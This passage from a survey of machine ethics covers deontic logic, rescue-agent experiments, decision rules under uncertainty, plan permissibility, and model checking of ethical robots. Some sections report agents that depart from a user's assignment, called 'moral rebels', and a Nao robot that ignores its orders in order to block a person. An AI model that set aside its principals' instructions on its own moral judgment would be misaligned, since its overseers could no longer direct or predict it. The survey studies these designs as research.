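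When only one of these situations arises, the agent follows the corresponding default. The defaults conflict when someone is blocking the bridge and another person is drowning on the far side of them, because the agent cannot both wait and rescue.

Horty's logic is used to find a set of defaults that an ideal reasoner could accept together. A default belongs in the set if its reason is present, the rest of the set does not contradict it, and no conflicting default of higher priority applies. At first the agent has no priorities, so there are two acceptable sets, one containing only δ₁ and the other only δ₂. The agent picks one at random. If it picks δ₁, a *shield* removes the step onto the bridge from the available actions, and the agent chooses among the rest using what it has learned about delivering packages quickly.

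A *moral judge*, either a human or a program, now tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent checks whether it has a default linking this reason to this action, adds one if not, and ranks it above every default in the set it followed. From then on, δ₂ has priority over δ₁. The set containing only δ₁ is no longer acceptable, because a stronger default defeats it, so next time the agent goes to the rescue.

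The judge only has to say what the agent should have done and why, which is how people normally criticise each other, whereas GenEth's ethicist has to give both actions a numerical score on every duty. Because what the agent learns from the judge's feedback is still a ranking, it would send the agent to the rescue however likely the person on the bridge was to drown as a result, unless the judge introduced a reason that distinguished such cases.

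Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but under their update rule it can leave the agent with no obligations. Suppose a second judge sees the agent rescue someone and objects that it should have waited because a person was on the bridge. The agent now ranks δ₁ above δ₂, but the algorithm doesn't delete the earlier, opposite priority. Each default defeats the other, so the only acceptable set is the empty one. That set imposes no obligations, so the shield removes no actions, and the agent is free to ignore the drowning person and push the other one off the bridge. For a first version, Baum and colleagues planned to get the feedback from a program with a consistent, handwritten theory. They had not yet tested the agent.

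### Five rescue agents

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compared five agents in a simulated rescue. A user assigns the agent one victim, and it may come across others on the way. A "moral rebel" is an agent that departs from its assignment for moral reasons. Each of the 1,000 random scenarios has a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones and a safe haven. The agent has 45 units of time to reach a victim, and its vehicle holds two.

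The agents differ in what can change their plans. The *amoral* agent goes straight to its assigned victim. The *utilitarian* agent detours to a victim within five squares if this raises its utility, a score that includes 100 points for each person rescued, 50 for each person on board and −100 for each death. The *deontic* agent keeps to its assignment but treats entering a hazard zone as a violation. The *utilitarian-deontic* agent makes detours and avoids hazards. The *dutiful* agent does the same, but detours only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time.

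Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every scenario twice. In one version each step into a hazard cost five extra units of time, and in the other it cost nothing extra but still counted as a violation. These are the results for the second version:

| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
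| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither entered a hazard. With the time penalty, the amoral agent's rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. Avoiding hazards then helped with the assignment, because going around a fire could be faster than going through it. The dutiful agent rescued the most people overall, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that it strikes the best balance.

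The results favour strict rules less than this suggests. Without the penalty, the amoral agent rescued the assigned victim every time, so all of them were within reach. The deontic and dutiful agents failed to rescue about 189 of the 1,000. Hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so most of these victims were probably inside one. An agent that ranks "stay out of hazards" above "rescue the victim" leaves them there, even when going in would not slow it down. In this simulation, the rule is the only reason to stay out of a hazard, though there may be good reasons for such a rule in a real fire.

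The comparison also puts utilitarianism at a disadvantage, because the utilitarian agent evaluates a detour only up to the moment when the extra victim is on board. It adds 50 points for that victim but does not subtract 100 for an assigned victim who will die later because of the delay. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would reject many of these detours even without a separate duty to its assignment.

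The dutiful agent may pick up only one extra victim per mission, which keeps a place free for the assigned victim. The utilitarian-deontic agent has no such limit and can fill its vehicle with other people. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the dutiful agent's advantage comes from checking the deadline and how much from keeping a place free.

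## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain or take several steps

The rules for comparing actions by duty mostly treat an action's scores as certain. In S₁, warning the patient gets a 1 for minimising harm whether or not she would listen. A designer who wants the robot to account for this uncertainty can use an *outcome matrix*. Its rows are the available actions, its columns are the possible states of the world that the agent does not control, and each cell gives the value of the result.

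Suppose the patient will be in pain this evening without her dose. The pain counts as −4, a warning as −1 because it interferes with her decision, and notifying the nurse as −2 because it interferes more. The nurse can always prevent the pain, but a warning works only if the patient is open to persuasion. With these invented numbers, the matrix is:

| | Open to persuasion | Determined to refuse |
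|---|---|---|
| Wait | −4 | −4 |
| Warn | −1 | −5 |
| Notify | −2 | −2 |

Warning is best in one column and worst in the other, and the robot does not know which column it is in.

### Horty's dominance rule

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty proposed a rule for choosing when outcomes are uncertain that uses no probabilities. Paul McNamara's review of the book explains that in Horty's model, time branches like a tree. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and each history has a number that ranks it against the others. An agent's action rules out some histories and leaves others open. The agent *sees to it* that something happens if it happens in every history that the action leaves open.

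Horty compares two actions separately in each state. Action *K* is at least as good as *K*′ if

$$\text{Value}(h) \ge \text{Value}(h') \quad \text{for every state } S, \text{ every } h \in K \cap S \text{ and every } h' \in K' \cap S,$$

where *K* ∩ *S* contains the histories that remain open when the agent does *K* in state *S*. *K* dominates *K*′ if *K* is at least as good as *K*′ but *K*′ is not at least as good as *K*. This is dominance across states of the world, not across duties. An action that nothing dominates is *optimal*, and the agent ought to see to whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. With finitely many actions there is always an optimal one, as *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) notes.

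In the robot's matrix, notifying dominates waiting, and warning and notifying are both optimal. Since both guarantee that the robot does something about the missed dose, it ought to intervene, but the rule doesn't determine which of the two it should choose.

Horty's best-known example is a gamble. An agent can keep $5 or stake it on a bet that pays $10 or nothing:

| | Bet would win | Bet would lose |
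|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 5 | 5 |

According to an older analysis, an agent ought to do whatever it does in the best possible history. Suppose the agent can either gamble or keep its money. In the best history it wins $10, which is impossible without gambling, so it ought to gamble. The size of the possible loss makes no difference. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Session 10* (2019) give a version in which losing is worth −20, and under the older analysis the agent still ought to gamble. Horty took the example as a decisive objection to that analysis. Under his own rule, neither action dominates the other, so the agent is not obliged either to gamble or to keep the money.

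The columns must not depend on what the agent does. Ruhr University Bochum illustrates this with a student who can study or slack:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 4 | 0 |
| Slack | 6 | 2 |

Slacking is better in both columns, but studying makes the first column more likely. If the student passes with probability 0.8 after studying and 0.1 after slacking, studying is worth 3.2 on average and slacking only 2.4. Horty avoids this mistake by counting only other agents' choices as states, which his models treat as independent of the agent's own choice. The care robot could easily make the same mistake if its columns were "she takes the pill" and "she doesn't". Waiting would be better in both because it never interferes, so the robot would never warn anybody.

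### Two robots in a hospital

The dominance rule needs a ranking of outcomes, and the ranking can come from duties. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, apply Horty's framework to two hospital robots. One robot can end a patient's life support, which would provide organs for other people. The other can withhold an expensive painkiller from a second patient to save the hospital money. The average utilities are:

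| | Painkiller given | Painkiller withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Life support stays on | 0 | 1 |
| Life support ends | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the outcomes are ranked by utility, ending life support dominates keeping it on, and withholding the painkiller dominates giving it. Baniasadi and colleagues also rank the outcomes by how much harm the robots do, and use utility only to break ties. In this ranking, the best outcome is that neither robot does harm. The second best is that only the painkiller is withheld, the third is that only life support is ended, and the worst is that both happen. Each robot therefore ought to look after its patient.

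The second robot's case shows why Horty compares actions state by state. Giving the painkiller can lead to the best outcome, but also to the third best if the other robot ends life support. Withholding it can lead to the second best. A comparison of all the outcomes at once therefore gives no verdict. Yet whatever the other robot does, giving the painkiller is better than withholding it. (The definition that Baniasadi and colleagues print compares all the outcomes at once, so it does not deliver their own verdict for this robot.)

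The harm ranking is also rather coarse. It treats killing one patient and leaving another in pain as equally bad, and the tie-break ranks the killing lower only because it produces less utility.

### Too few obligations

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses Horty's logic to state the obligations that RSS, a set of safety rules, places on self-driving cars, and finds that the rules have undesirable consequences. The logic is useful here because it makes a rule's implications explicit, but it often recommends too little to guide action.

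McNamara imagines having an appointment that he can reach only by driving. At many junctions another driver could run a red light and kill him. In that state, staying at home is better, so driving does not dominate it, and he has no obligation to keep his appointment. Nearly every obligation is open to this objection, because other people can nearly always interfere. The care robot would have no obligation to bring a dose across the room if someone might trip over the robot.

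McNamara accepts that dominance may be all people can use when they have no idea what others will do. In ordinary life people know more than that, though usually not exact probabilities, and he thinks they must rely on something stronger than dominance.

### Expected value

The usual stronger rule is to weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,\text{Value}(a, s).$$

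If *p* is the chance of winning Horty's bet, gambling is worth 10*p*, so the agent should gamble if *p* is above one half. If *p* is the chance that the patient is open to persuasion, warning her is worth −1 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 5. Notifying is worth −2, so warning her is better if *p* is above three quarters.

Expected value ranks every action, but it needs more information than dominance does. Horty avoided it because he thought probabilities, especially of other agents' choices, are often unavailable or meaningless. It also requires values that measure how much better one outcome is than another, while dominance requires only the order of the outcomes. In the robot's matrix, changing the pain from −4 to −8 does not change the dominance verdict, but under expected value the robot should then warn the patient only if *p* is above seven eighths.

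### Could the agent defend its choice afterwards?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different way to handle uncertainty, called *hypothetical retrospection*. The agent imagines itself at the end of each possible course of events and considers whether it could still defend its decision, given what it knew when it decided.

In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can defend her choice because she had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no good defence for passing up that chance. So she should toss the coin.

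Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn this into an algorithm. For every possible outcome of every action, the program generates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for one action attacks an argument for another if both of these conditions hold:

1. The other action's outcome violates a moral principle that this outcome does not.
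2. The other action was more likely to violate that principle.

For utilitarianism, the conditions are that the other outcome has lower utility and the other action had lower expected utility. The second condition protects the person who loses the coin toss. An action's *acceptability* is the total probability of its outcomes that no argument attacks, and the agent chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

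When utilitarianism is the only theory and has a single scale of utility, this procedure always agrees with expected value. An action with the highest expected value cannot be attacked, because the second condition fails. Any action with a lower expected value has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the top action, so it loses some acceptability. The advice about Horty's bet is still to gamble if the chance of winning is above one half.

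The procedure can give different results when it combines several theories. Kolker and colleagues imagine a university library system that infers from other students' loans that one book is very useful for tomorrow's test. It can recommend the book to a student who has started revising late, but this would misuse the other students' data. The student's probability of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with a recommendation and 0.3 without one. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

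If passing is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the system should recommend the book. If discovery counts as −1, the expected utility of recommending falls to 0.49, still above the 0.3 for keeping quiet. If discovery counts as −5, it falls to 0.29, and the system should keep quiet.

Kolker and colleagues then return to counting only the student's result and add a ban on misusing data. Every outcome of recommending now violates the ban, so its acceptability is 0. Keeping quiet is open to attack only when the student fails, which has probability 0.7, so keeping quiet has an acceptability of 0.3 and ranks first.

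The result would be the same if the student's life depended on the book instead of a test. Acceptability measures how likely it is that someone could fault the decision, but not how serious the fault would be. A 70% chance of letting somebody die therefore counts as more acceptable than a certain breach of a minor rule. A designer can prevent this by ranking the theories, though that brings back the problems of a strict ranking.

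In the apple example, Kolker and colleagues put the holiday in a higher class of utility than the apple, so no number of apples can outweigh it. They acknowledge that this strict ranking would justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

### Stealing insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the procedure from single actions to *policies*, which specify an action for every state and time. Its examples concern Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some but has not given him permission to take it. Each death counts as −10.

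In the small version, Hal needs to survive two hours until a delivery. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome of stealing | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.1 | −20 |

The expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, so a utilitarian would steal. Under an absolute ban on stealing, Hal should wait. When the two theories have equal rank, the program compares the policies' *non-acceptability*, the probability of an outcome that some argument attacks. For waiting this is 0.84, because whenever Hal dies, there is an argument that stealing might have saved both of them. For stealing it is 1, because every outcome involves a theft. Hal should therefore wait.

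(The printed formula counts every attack separately. That would raise the figure for stealing to 3, because three possible outcomes of waiting attack each outcome of stealing. The verdict is the same here, but in general it would then depend on how finely the designer divides up the future.)

In the larger version, the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. He has to get to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of arrest, and search it. He can also leave money. The program considers Hal's well-being and Carla's as separate theories, and can add a rule about stealing:

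| Theories | Policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Equal, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Equal, with a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

(The results table lists Carla below Hal in the last of these runs, but the figure fits equal ranks.)

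The 0.109 comes from attacks on Carla's behalf, and it disappears when Hal's interests rank first and block those attacks. Adding the ban raises the figure by 0.128, which matches the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The large payment has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, so the last rule adds only 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038.

These figures explain why the ban leads Hal to wait in the small version but not in the larger one. In the small version he steals at once, so he breaks the rule in every outcome. In the larger version he usually dies or gets arrested before he reaches the insulin, and in those outcomes he has stolen nothing. The ban therefore counts for less when the theft is less likely to succeed, although a poor chance of success seems an odd reason to steal.

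The larger problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the program solved it in about 60 milliseconds or less on a laptop. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, so *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* recommends the method for small problems that need ethical scrutiny.

### Judging a whole plan

Even when outcomes are certain, an agent can choose badly by judging each step of a plan separately. Suppose utility falls from 0 to −1 when a robot leaves a patient to fetch her medication, and rises to 4 when it returns with the medication. If the robot compares only the next step with staying, it will never fetch the medication.

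The opposite mistake is to conclude that a plan did no harm because none of its steps made a difference by itself. Suppose a robot gives a patient two drugs, either of which is enough to make her ill. The plan made her ill, even though she would still be ill if the robot had left out only one of the drugs.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define moral principles for whole plans. Their model has a starting state, a goal, actions, and outside events that happen at set times. Actions and facts have moral values, and the value of a plan's result is the sum of the values of the facts in the final state. They test six principles on two versions of the trolley problem.

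In the lever case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. The goal in both cases is for the five to survive. Their survival counts as 5 and their deaths as −5, while the one person's survival counts as 1 and death as −1. Acting therefore gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. Pushing somebody also has a value of −1 as an action, whereas pulling a lever has a value of 0.

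| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Lever | Footbridge | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state has a higher value | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not remove any harm in the final state | No | No | co-NP-complete |
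| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| No harm as a means | No harm in the final state helps to bring about the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets several conditions on its actions, goals, means and total value | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means to the goal by removing it from the effects of the actions and checking whether the agent still reaches the goal. In the lever case, the five would still have lived if the trolley had not killed the man on the side track, so his death is not a means. In the footbridge case, the five would have died if the push had not put the man on the track, so his death is a means.

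Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, since there are no actions to leave out. The version based on Asimov's first law also forbids failing to prevent harm. In both trolley cases, somebody dies whatever the bystander does, and for each death there is another plan that would have avoided it, so this version rules out every plan, including doing nothing.

The last column of the table shows how the work grows with the size of the problem. For deontology, a program only has to look up the value of each action. For the do-no-harm principle, it may have to consider every combination of actions that the agent could have left out, as in the case of the two drugs. A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ such combinations, more than a billion. It can be hard to find a combination whose omission makes the harm disappear but easy to check a given one, which is characteristic of co-NP-complete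 problems.

Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are harder still, because the program has to consider every other plan the agent could have followed. Lindner and colleagues prove this for utilitarianism by adding two buttons to any planning problem, each worth 1 point. The agent can always press the first, but the second works only once the agent has solved the original problem. Pressing just the first button is permissible only if the agent cannot get 2 points, which means that the original problem has no solution. Checking whether this one-step plan is permissible is therefore at least as hard as finding out whether a planning problem has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete.

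These are worst-case results, so short plans may still be quick to check.

Under these definitions, only the final state counts, so a care robot could leave its patient in pain all afternoon and relieve the pain in the evening without violating the do-no-harm principle. Lindner and colleagues suggest fixing this by adding a fact such as "she has been in pain", which stays true once the harm has occurred.

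### Doing the job within a moral limit

A robot also needs a way to combine its task with its duties over a whole plan. Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed one in *Ethically compliant sequential decision making* (2021). Their agent plans in a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives, for each action, the probability of moving from one state to another and the reward for doing so. As *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes it, the agent maximises its expected reward for the task subject to the constraint of a moral principle. It finds the policy that does this by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity within limits.

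In the version for Ross's prima facie duties, neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the designer sets a tolerance τ for the expected total. If *V*(π) is the task value of policy π and *J*(π) is its expected penalty, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \le \tau.$$

Suppose a robot delivers medication at night and has a duty not to disturb sleeping patients. These are its policies, with invented numbers:

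| Policy | Task value | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the bedrooms | 10 | 4 |
| Use the corridor at full speed | 8 | 2 |
| Use the corridor slowly | 5 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0, the robot goes slowly along the corridor. At 2 it speeds up, and at 4 it cuts through the bedrooms.

An advantage of this approach is that the limit holds however high the task value is. With a tolerance of 2, the robot stays out of the bedrooms even if cutting through them has a task value of 1,000. In a weighted sum, a large enough task value would outweigh any penalty.

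Below the limit, however, the duties have no influence. With a tolerance of 2, the robot races down the corridor even if going slowly would barely reduce the task value. In Ross's theory, by contrast, a duty keeps its force even when something outweighs it. A designer could improve the model by subtracting the penalty from the task value as well as limiting the penalty, but would then have to decide how much task value to subtract for each unit of penalty.

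The tolerance also applies to an expected total, so a 2% chance of an injury with a penalty of 100 uses as much of the allowance as a certain disturbance with a penalty of 2. Because penalties accumulate, a limit that suits one delivery may be impossible to meet over a whole night. If no policy stays within the limit, the planner returns none, and someone has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case. Hypothetical retrospection avoids this problem by selecting the policy least open to criticism, even if that policy is bad.

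The constraint can also be a statement in a logic of obligation. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a descendant of Horty's logic that includes probabilities. The agent learns a policy that maximises the value of its mission while satisfying an obligation. Makarova and Abbas show that their method reaches a local maximum, meaning a policy that small permitted changes cannot improve, though a very different policy might be better.

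*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* instead puts the limit on the task's cost. The designer sets a budget, and the program chooses the least criticisable policy within it. If several tie, it chooses the one with the lowest cost. The budget is meant to stop an agent from doing good deeds forever and never finishing its job, like an investment program that gives a company's money to charity until the company is bankrupt. In the larger insulin problem, a budget of 18.5 led the program to choose a compromise, the policy that was best for Carla among those within Hal's budget.

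## What can be proved about the agent's choices

A program that checked all 1,024 of the care robot's matrices would prove something about that one robot. Researchers have also proved more general results about mathematical definitions of agents and about the programs that carry them out. It is harder to prove anything about what happens to the patient, because that also depends on the drug, the building and the patient herself.

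### The robot's choice as a set of arguments

Liao and colleagues set out to prove that ranking actions by the principle gives the same result as weighing arguments for and against each action. They again use assumption-based argumentation, as they did for the contradictory battery readings, but here each assumption is that one action's duty scores are acceptable.

If the scores for warning are acceptable, the robot should warn. Clause 7 ranks warning above charging, so there is also an argument that if the scores for warning are acceptable, those for charging are not. This argument attacks every argument that relies on the scores for charging. In S₁ there are ten arguments in all:

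| If these scores are acceptable | then it follows that |
|---|---|
| Warn | the robot should warn; the scores for notifying, seeking a task and charging are not acceptable |
| Notify | the robot should notify; the scores for seeking a task and charging are not acceptable |
| Seek task | the robot should seek a task; the scores for charging are not acceptable |
| Charge | the robot should charge |

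(The filter for actions that satisfy no duty removes reminding and engaging.)

An *accepted set* is a set of arguments that a consistent reasoner could hold together. No member attacks another, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. The set must also include every argument it can defend in this way. In S₁, nothing attacks the four arguments that rely on warning, and they defeat the other six. S₁ therefore has only one accepted set, and "warn" is the only action in it.

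An action is *sceptically justified* if it appears in every accepted set and *credulously justified* if it appears in at least one. (Liao and colleagues define the second term as "at least one but not all". By that definition, warning would not be credulously justified in S₁, and their own main example would contradict the second proposition below.) They state two main results:

1. If the agent has a unique solution, meaning only one action can come first, there is exactly one accepted set.
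2. An action is a solution exactly when it is credulously justified.

The proof of the first result generalises the case of S₁. If one action strictly beats all the others, nothing attacks its arguments, so they belong to every accepted set and defeat all other arguments.

The second result also covers ties. Suppose the robot's battery is low and its only options are charging and seeking a task, which tie under the published clauses. Each action supplies an argument against the other. One accepted set contains charging, another contains seeking a task, and a third is empty because a cautious reasoner may accept neither. Both actions are in an accepted set, so both are credulously justified and the robot can do either.

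The translation into arguments helps explain the robot's choices. If a nurse asks why the robot did not charge in S₁, the answer is the argument that defeated charging, namely that under clause 7, preventing harm to the patient justifies the loss of readiness.

### Testing the second result on a cycle

For the patient with the sore hip, resting is preferable to stretching, stretching is preferable to walking, and walking is preferable to resting. Liao and colleagues define a solution as an action that comes first in some ordering under the principle. They write the ordering for S₁ as a chain in which each action is preferable to the next. Each of the patient's three options comes first in such a chain, so all three are solutions by this definition.

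None of them is justified, however. To accept resting, a reasoner has to answer the attack from walking. Only stretching attacks walking, but resting attacks stretching, so no accepted set can contain both. Accepting stretching or walking raises the same problem. The only accepted set is therefore empty, and the second result fails. A tie does not cause this problem, because each of the two actions can answer the other's attack.

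The mistake in the proof is to treat the first action in the ordering as at least as good as every action that attacks it. In a chain, the first action only has to be preferable to the second. If a solution were defined more strictly, as an action at least as good as every other, the cycle would have no solutions and no justified actions. The two sets would then match, but the robot would have no action to choose.

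The result can fail without a cycle too. Three of the robot's features cause this:

- *Broken chains.* In the earlier example with readiness scores of 0, 1 and 2, the action with 0 can head a chain of ties. It is not justified, because the action with 2 strictly beats it and it has no compatible defender. Here the arguments give the better answer.
- *Missing verdicts.* Let actions A, B and C score −1, 2 and −2 for readiness, 0, 1 and 2 for good, and 1, 0 and 0 for autonomy. Under the robot's clauses A beats B and B beats C, but no clause compares A with C. A therefore defends C by defeating B, and both A and C end up in the only accepted set. C is justified even though B is available and strictly better.
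- *The filter.* Suppose the robot can wait quietly, which scores 0 on every duty, or bring a diabetic patient a large cake, which scores 1 for good and −2 for minimising harm. Clause 7 ranks waiting first. But waiting satisfies no duty, so it gets no argument, and the robot brings the cake.

If every pair of actions has a verdict or a tie, and the filter removes nothing, an action is justified exactly when no other action strictly beats it. An unbeaten action can defend itself against every attack. A beaten action would need a third action to defend it, but the principle also compares those two, so at least one attacks the other and no accepted set can contain both. The arguments therefore select the same actions as a program that compares every pair and keeps the unbeaten ones, and an empty accepted set means the verdicts contain a cycle.

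These results hold for any principle of the right form, even an immoral one. If the ethicist had reversed every sign under "minimise harm", the robot could still have a single accepted set and a clear justification for hurting the patient.

### Checking every run of a program

Researchers use *model checking* to test whether the robot's program follows the definition, since a theorem about the definition does not show this. A second program, the model checker, explores every possible run of the robot's program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker produces a run that violates it.

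Dennis and colleagues used this method on the unmanned aircraft that ranks its plans by the ethical concerns they violate. They showed that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis describes three ways of generating the cases:

- The plans had no content, and the checker tried every combination of violated concerns. With four concerns, each plan has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of violations, so two plans have 256 combinations.
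- The plans and their consequences were fixed, but the checker varied which plans were available.
- The plans and consequences were fixed, but the checker varied whether each plan succeeded when the aircraft tried it.

One set of fixed plans was for the emergency landing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version with a fourth option, an empty field, which is the only one that violates no principle. The four options give 16 combinations of available plans, including one in which no plan is available. The checker confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available.

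The proof covers the agent's choice only "to the best of its beliefs". The checker varies what the agent believes about its plans and tests whether the choice fits those beliefs. If the aircraft believes a field is empty when children are lying in the long grass, it will land there, and the proof will still be correct. The property also assumes that some plan is the least unethical, but when there are three or more plans, equal ranks can mean that none is.

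Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied model checking to the ethical module of a physical robot. They put two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One played a human, and the other simulated each of its possible tasks to predict the outcome. The second robot compared the tasks by a version of Asimov's laws, with human safety first, obedience second and its own safety third. In the demonstrations, it kept away from a dangerous object when it had no orders and approached the object when ordered to. When the "human" headed for the object, the second robot ignored its orders and moved into the "human's" path.

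For the proof, the checker supplied every possible result of comparing the tasks. With two tasks there were 1,192 states to explore, and checking each property took less than a minute. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the checker after a week. They also tried to prove that the robot always chooses some task, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. Some of the comparisons it generated were not transitive, and in those cases the program selects no task.

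Bremner and colleagues therefore set the checker to assume that the comparisons were transitive. This left 1,708,076 states, and the proofs about Asimov's laws took between 64 and 76 hours each. The assumption is reasonable for this robot because it compares distances and times, and Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs of it. It would not be safe for the care robot, whose ten clauses can produce a cycle.

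### From correct choices to people's safety

Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". An earlier experiment by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), reported in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, illustrates the difference. They simulated a robot and two people on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could save people by getting in their way.

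The checker proved that the robot always reached its own destination and never chose an action that would let someone fall if another action would not. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues could prove only that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

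Physical robots did considerably worse. In earlier trials with small wheeled robots standing in for the people, the rescuer saved at least one of the two in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise and on who moved first. Bremner and colleagues report that the probabilities calculated from the grid were very different from those in the experiments. A proof about a grid is a good guide to a real rescue only if the grid represents the physical setting accurately.

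### The smart home that would not evacuate

A program can also apply its moral theory correctly and still get an obvious case wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that controls the lights and can tell the occupants to evacuate. A fire starts while it is dark. If the lights are on, the occupants can see. If they can see and the home tells them to evacuate, they leave and are safe. Their safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity.

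The home follows the principle of double effect, in a version with five conditions:

1. the action is not bad in itself;
2. none of its intended consequences is bad;
3. at least one intended consequence is good;
4. nothing bad is a means to something good;
5. the total value of the consequences is positive.

Turning on the lights and evacuating has a total value of 10 − 1 = 9. But the lights are slightly bad because they use electricity, and nobody would get out without them, so something bad is a means to something good. Condition 4 therefore forbids the evacuation. Telling people to evacuate in the dark would achieve nothing, so the home leaves everyone in the fire.

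The mistake was in the *encoding*, the list of facts, values and causal links that the designers gave the program. The program itself applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher use the fire to argue, against some researchers, that a system needs further proof even if the people affected can read and approve its encoding. Each line of this encoding looks harmless, and many readers would have approved it.

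The designers at first disagreed about how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards separating the lights from the electricity they use. Having the lights on would then be neutral, and using electricity would be a side effect that helps nobody escape.

This satisfies condition 4 but doesn't fully repair the simplified encoding as printed, which lists only two intended consequences, that the lights are on and that people leave the house. If facts without a listed value count as 0, neither consequence is good, so condition 3 still forbids the evacuation. The designers also need to list people's safety as an intended consequence. All five conditions then hold, and the total is still 9. Because one fault can hide another, rerunning the check after every repair is worthwhile.

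### Which properties are worth proving

Ideally, we would prove that the agent always does the right thing. This property is hard to state formally because people disagree about what is right, as the trolley cases show. Dennis and Fisher suggest proving two more modest kinds of property instead.

*The program applies its theory correctly.* For many theories, this means it always chooses the least bad option by the theory's own standard. The proof about the aircraft's plan order is an example.

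*The rules give the right answer in particular scenarios.* The designers pick a situation in which the right action is clear and check that the agent chooses it. They can leave some details unspecified. For example, they tried to prove that the smart home evacuates in any fire, by day or by night.

Engineers call the first task verification and the second validation. The smart home passes verification but fails validation. Dennis also recommends checking that the system respects overriding safety requirements and the law. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent that adapts to its users' values over time could retest itself on standard scenarios and report any conflict with ordinary ethics.

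For the care robot, a property of the first kind would be that it never performs an action when another available action ranks strictly higher. A property of the second kind would be that it always notifies the overseer when a patient has stayed immobile for a long time and ignored a warning. Testing the second kind requires agreement only on the case, not on a theory. GenEth also learns from agreed cases, so the designers should set some aside for testing.

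Scenario checks cover only the scenarios somebody has thought of. A fire at night is an obvious one for a smart home, but there may be others that nobody considers until they happen.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Some researchers argue that there are moral questions no machine can reliably answer, however well its designers choose the rules. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers new software for a railway switch. A robot guard must decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. The argument has four premises:

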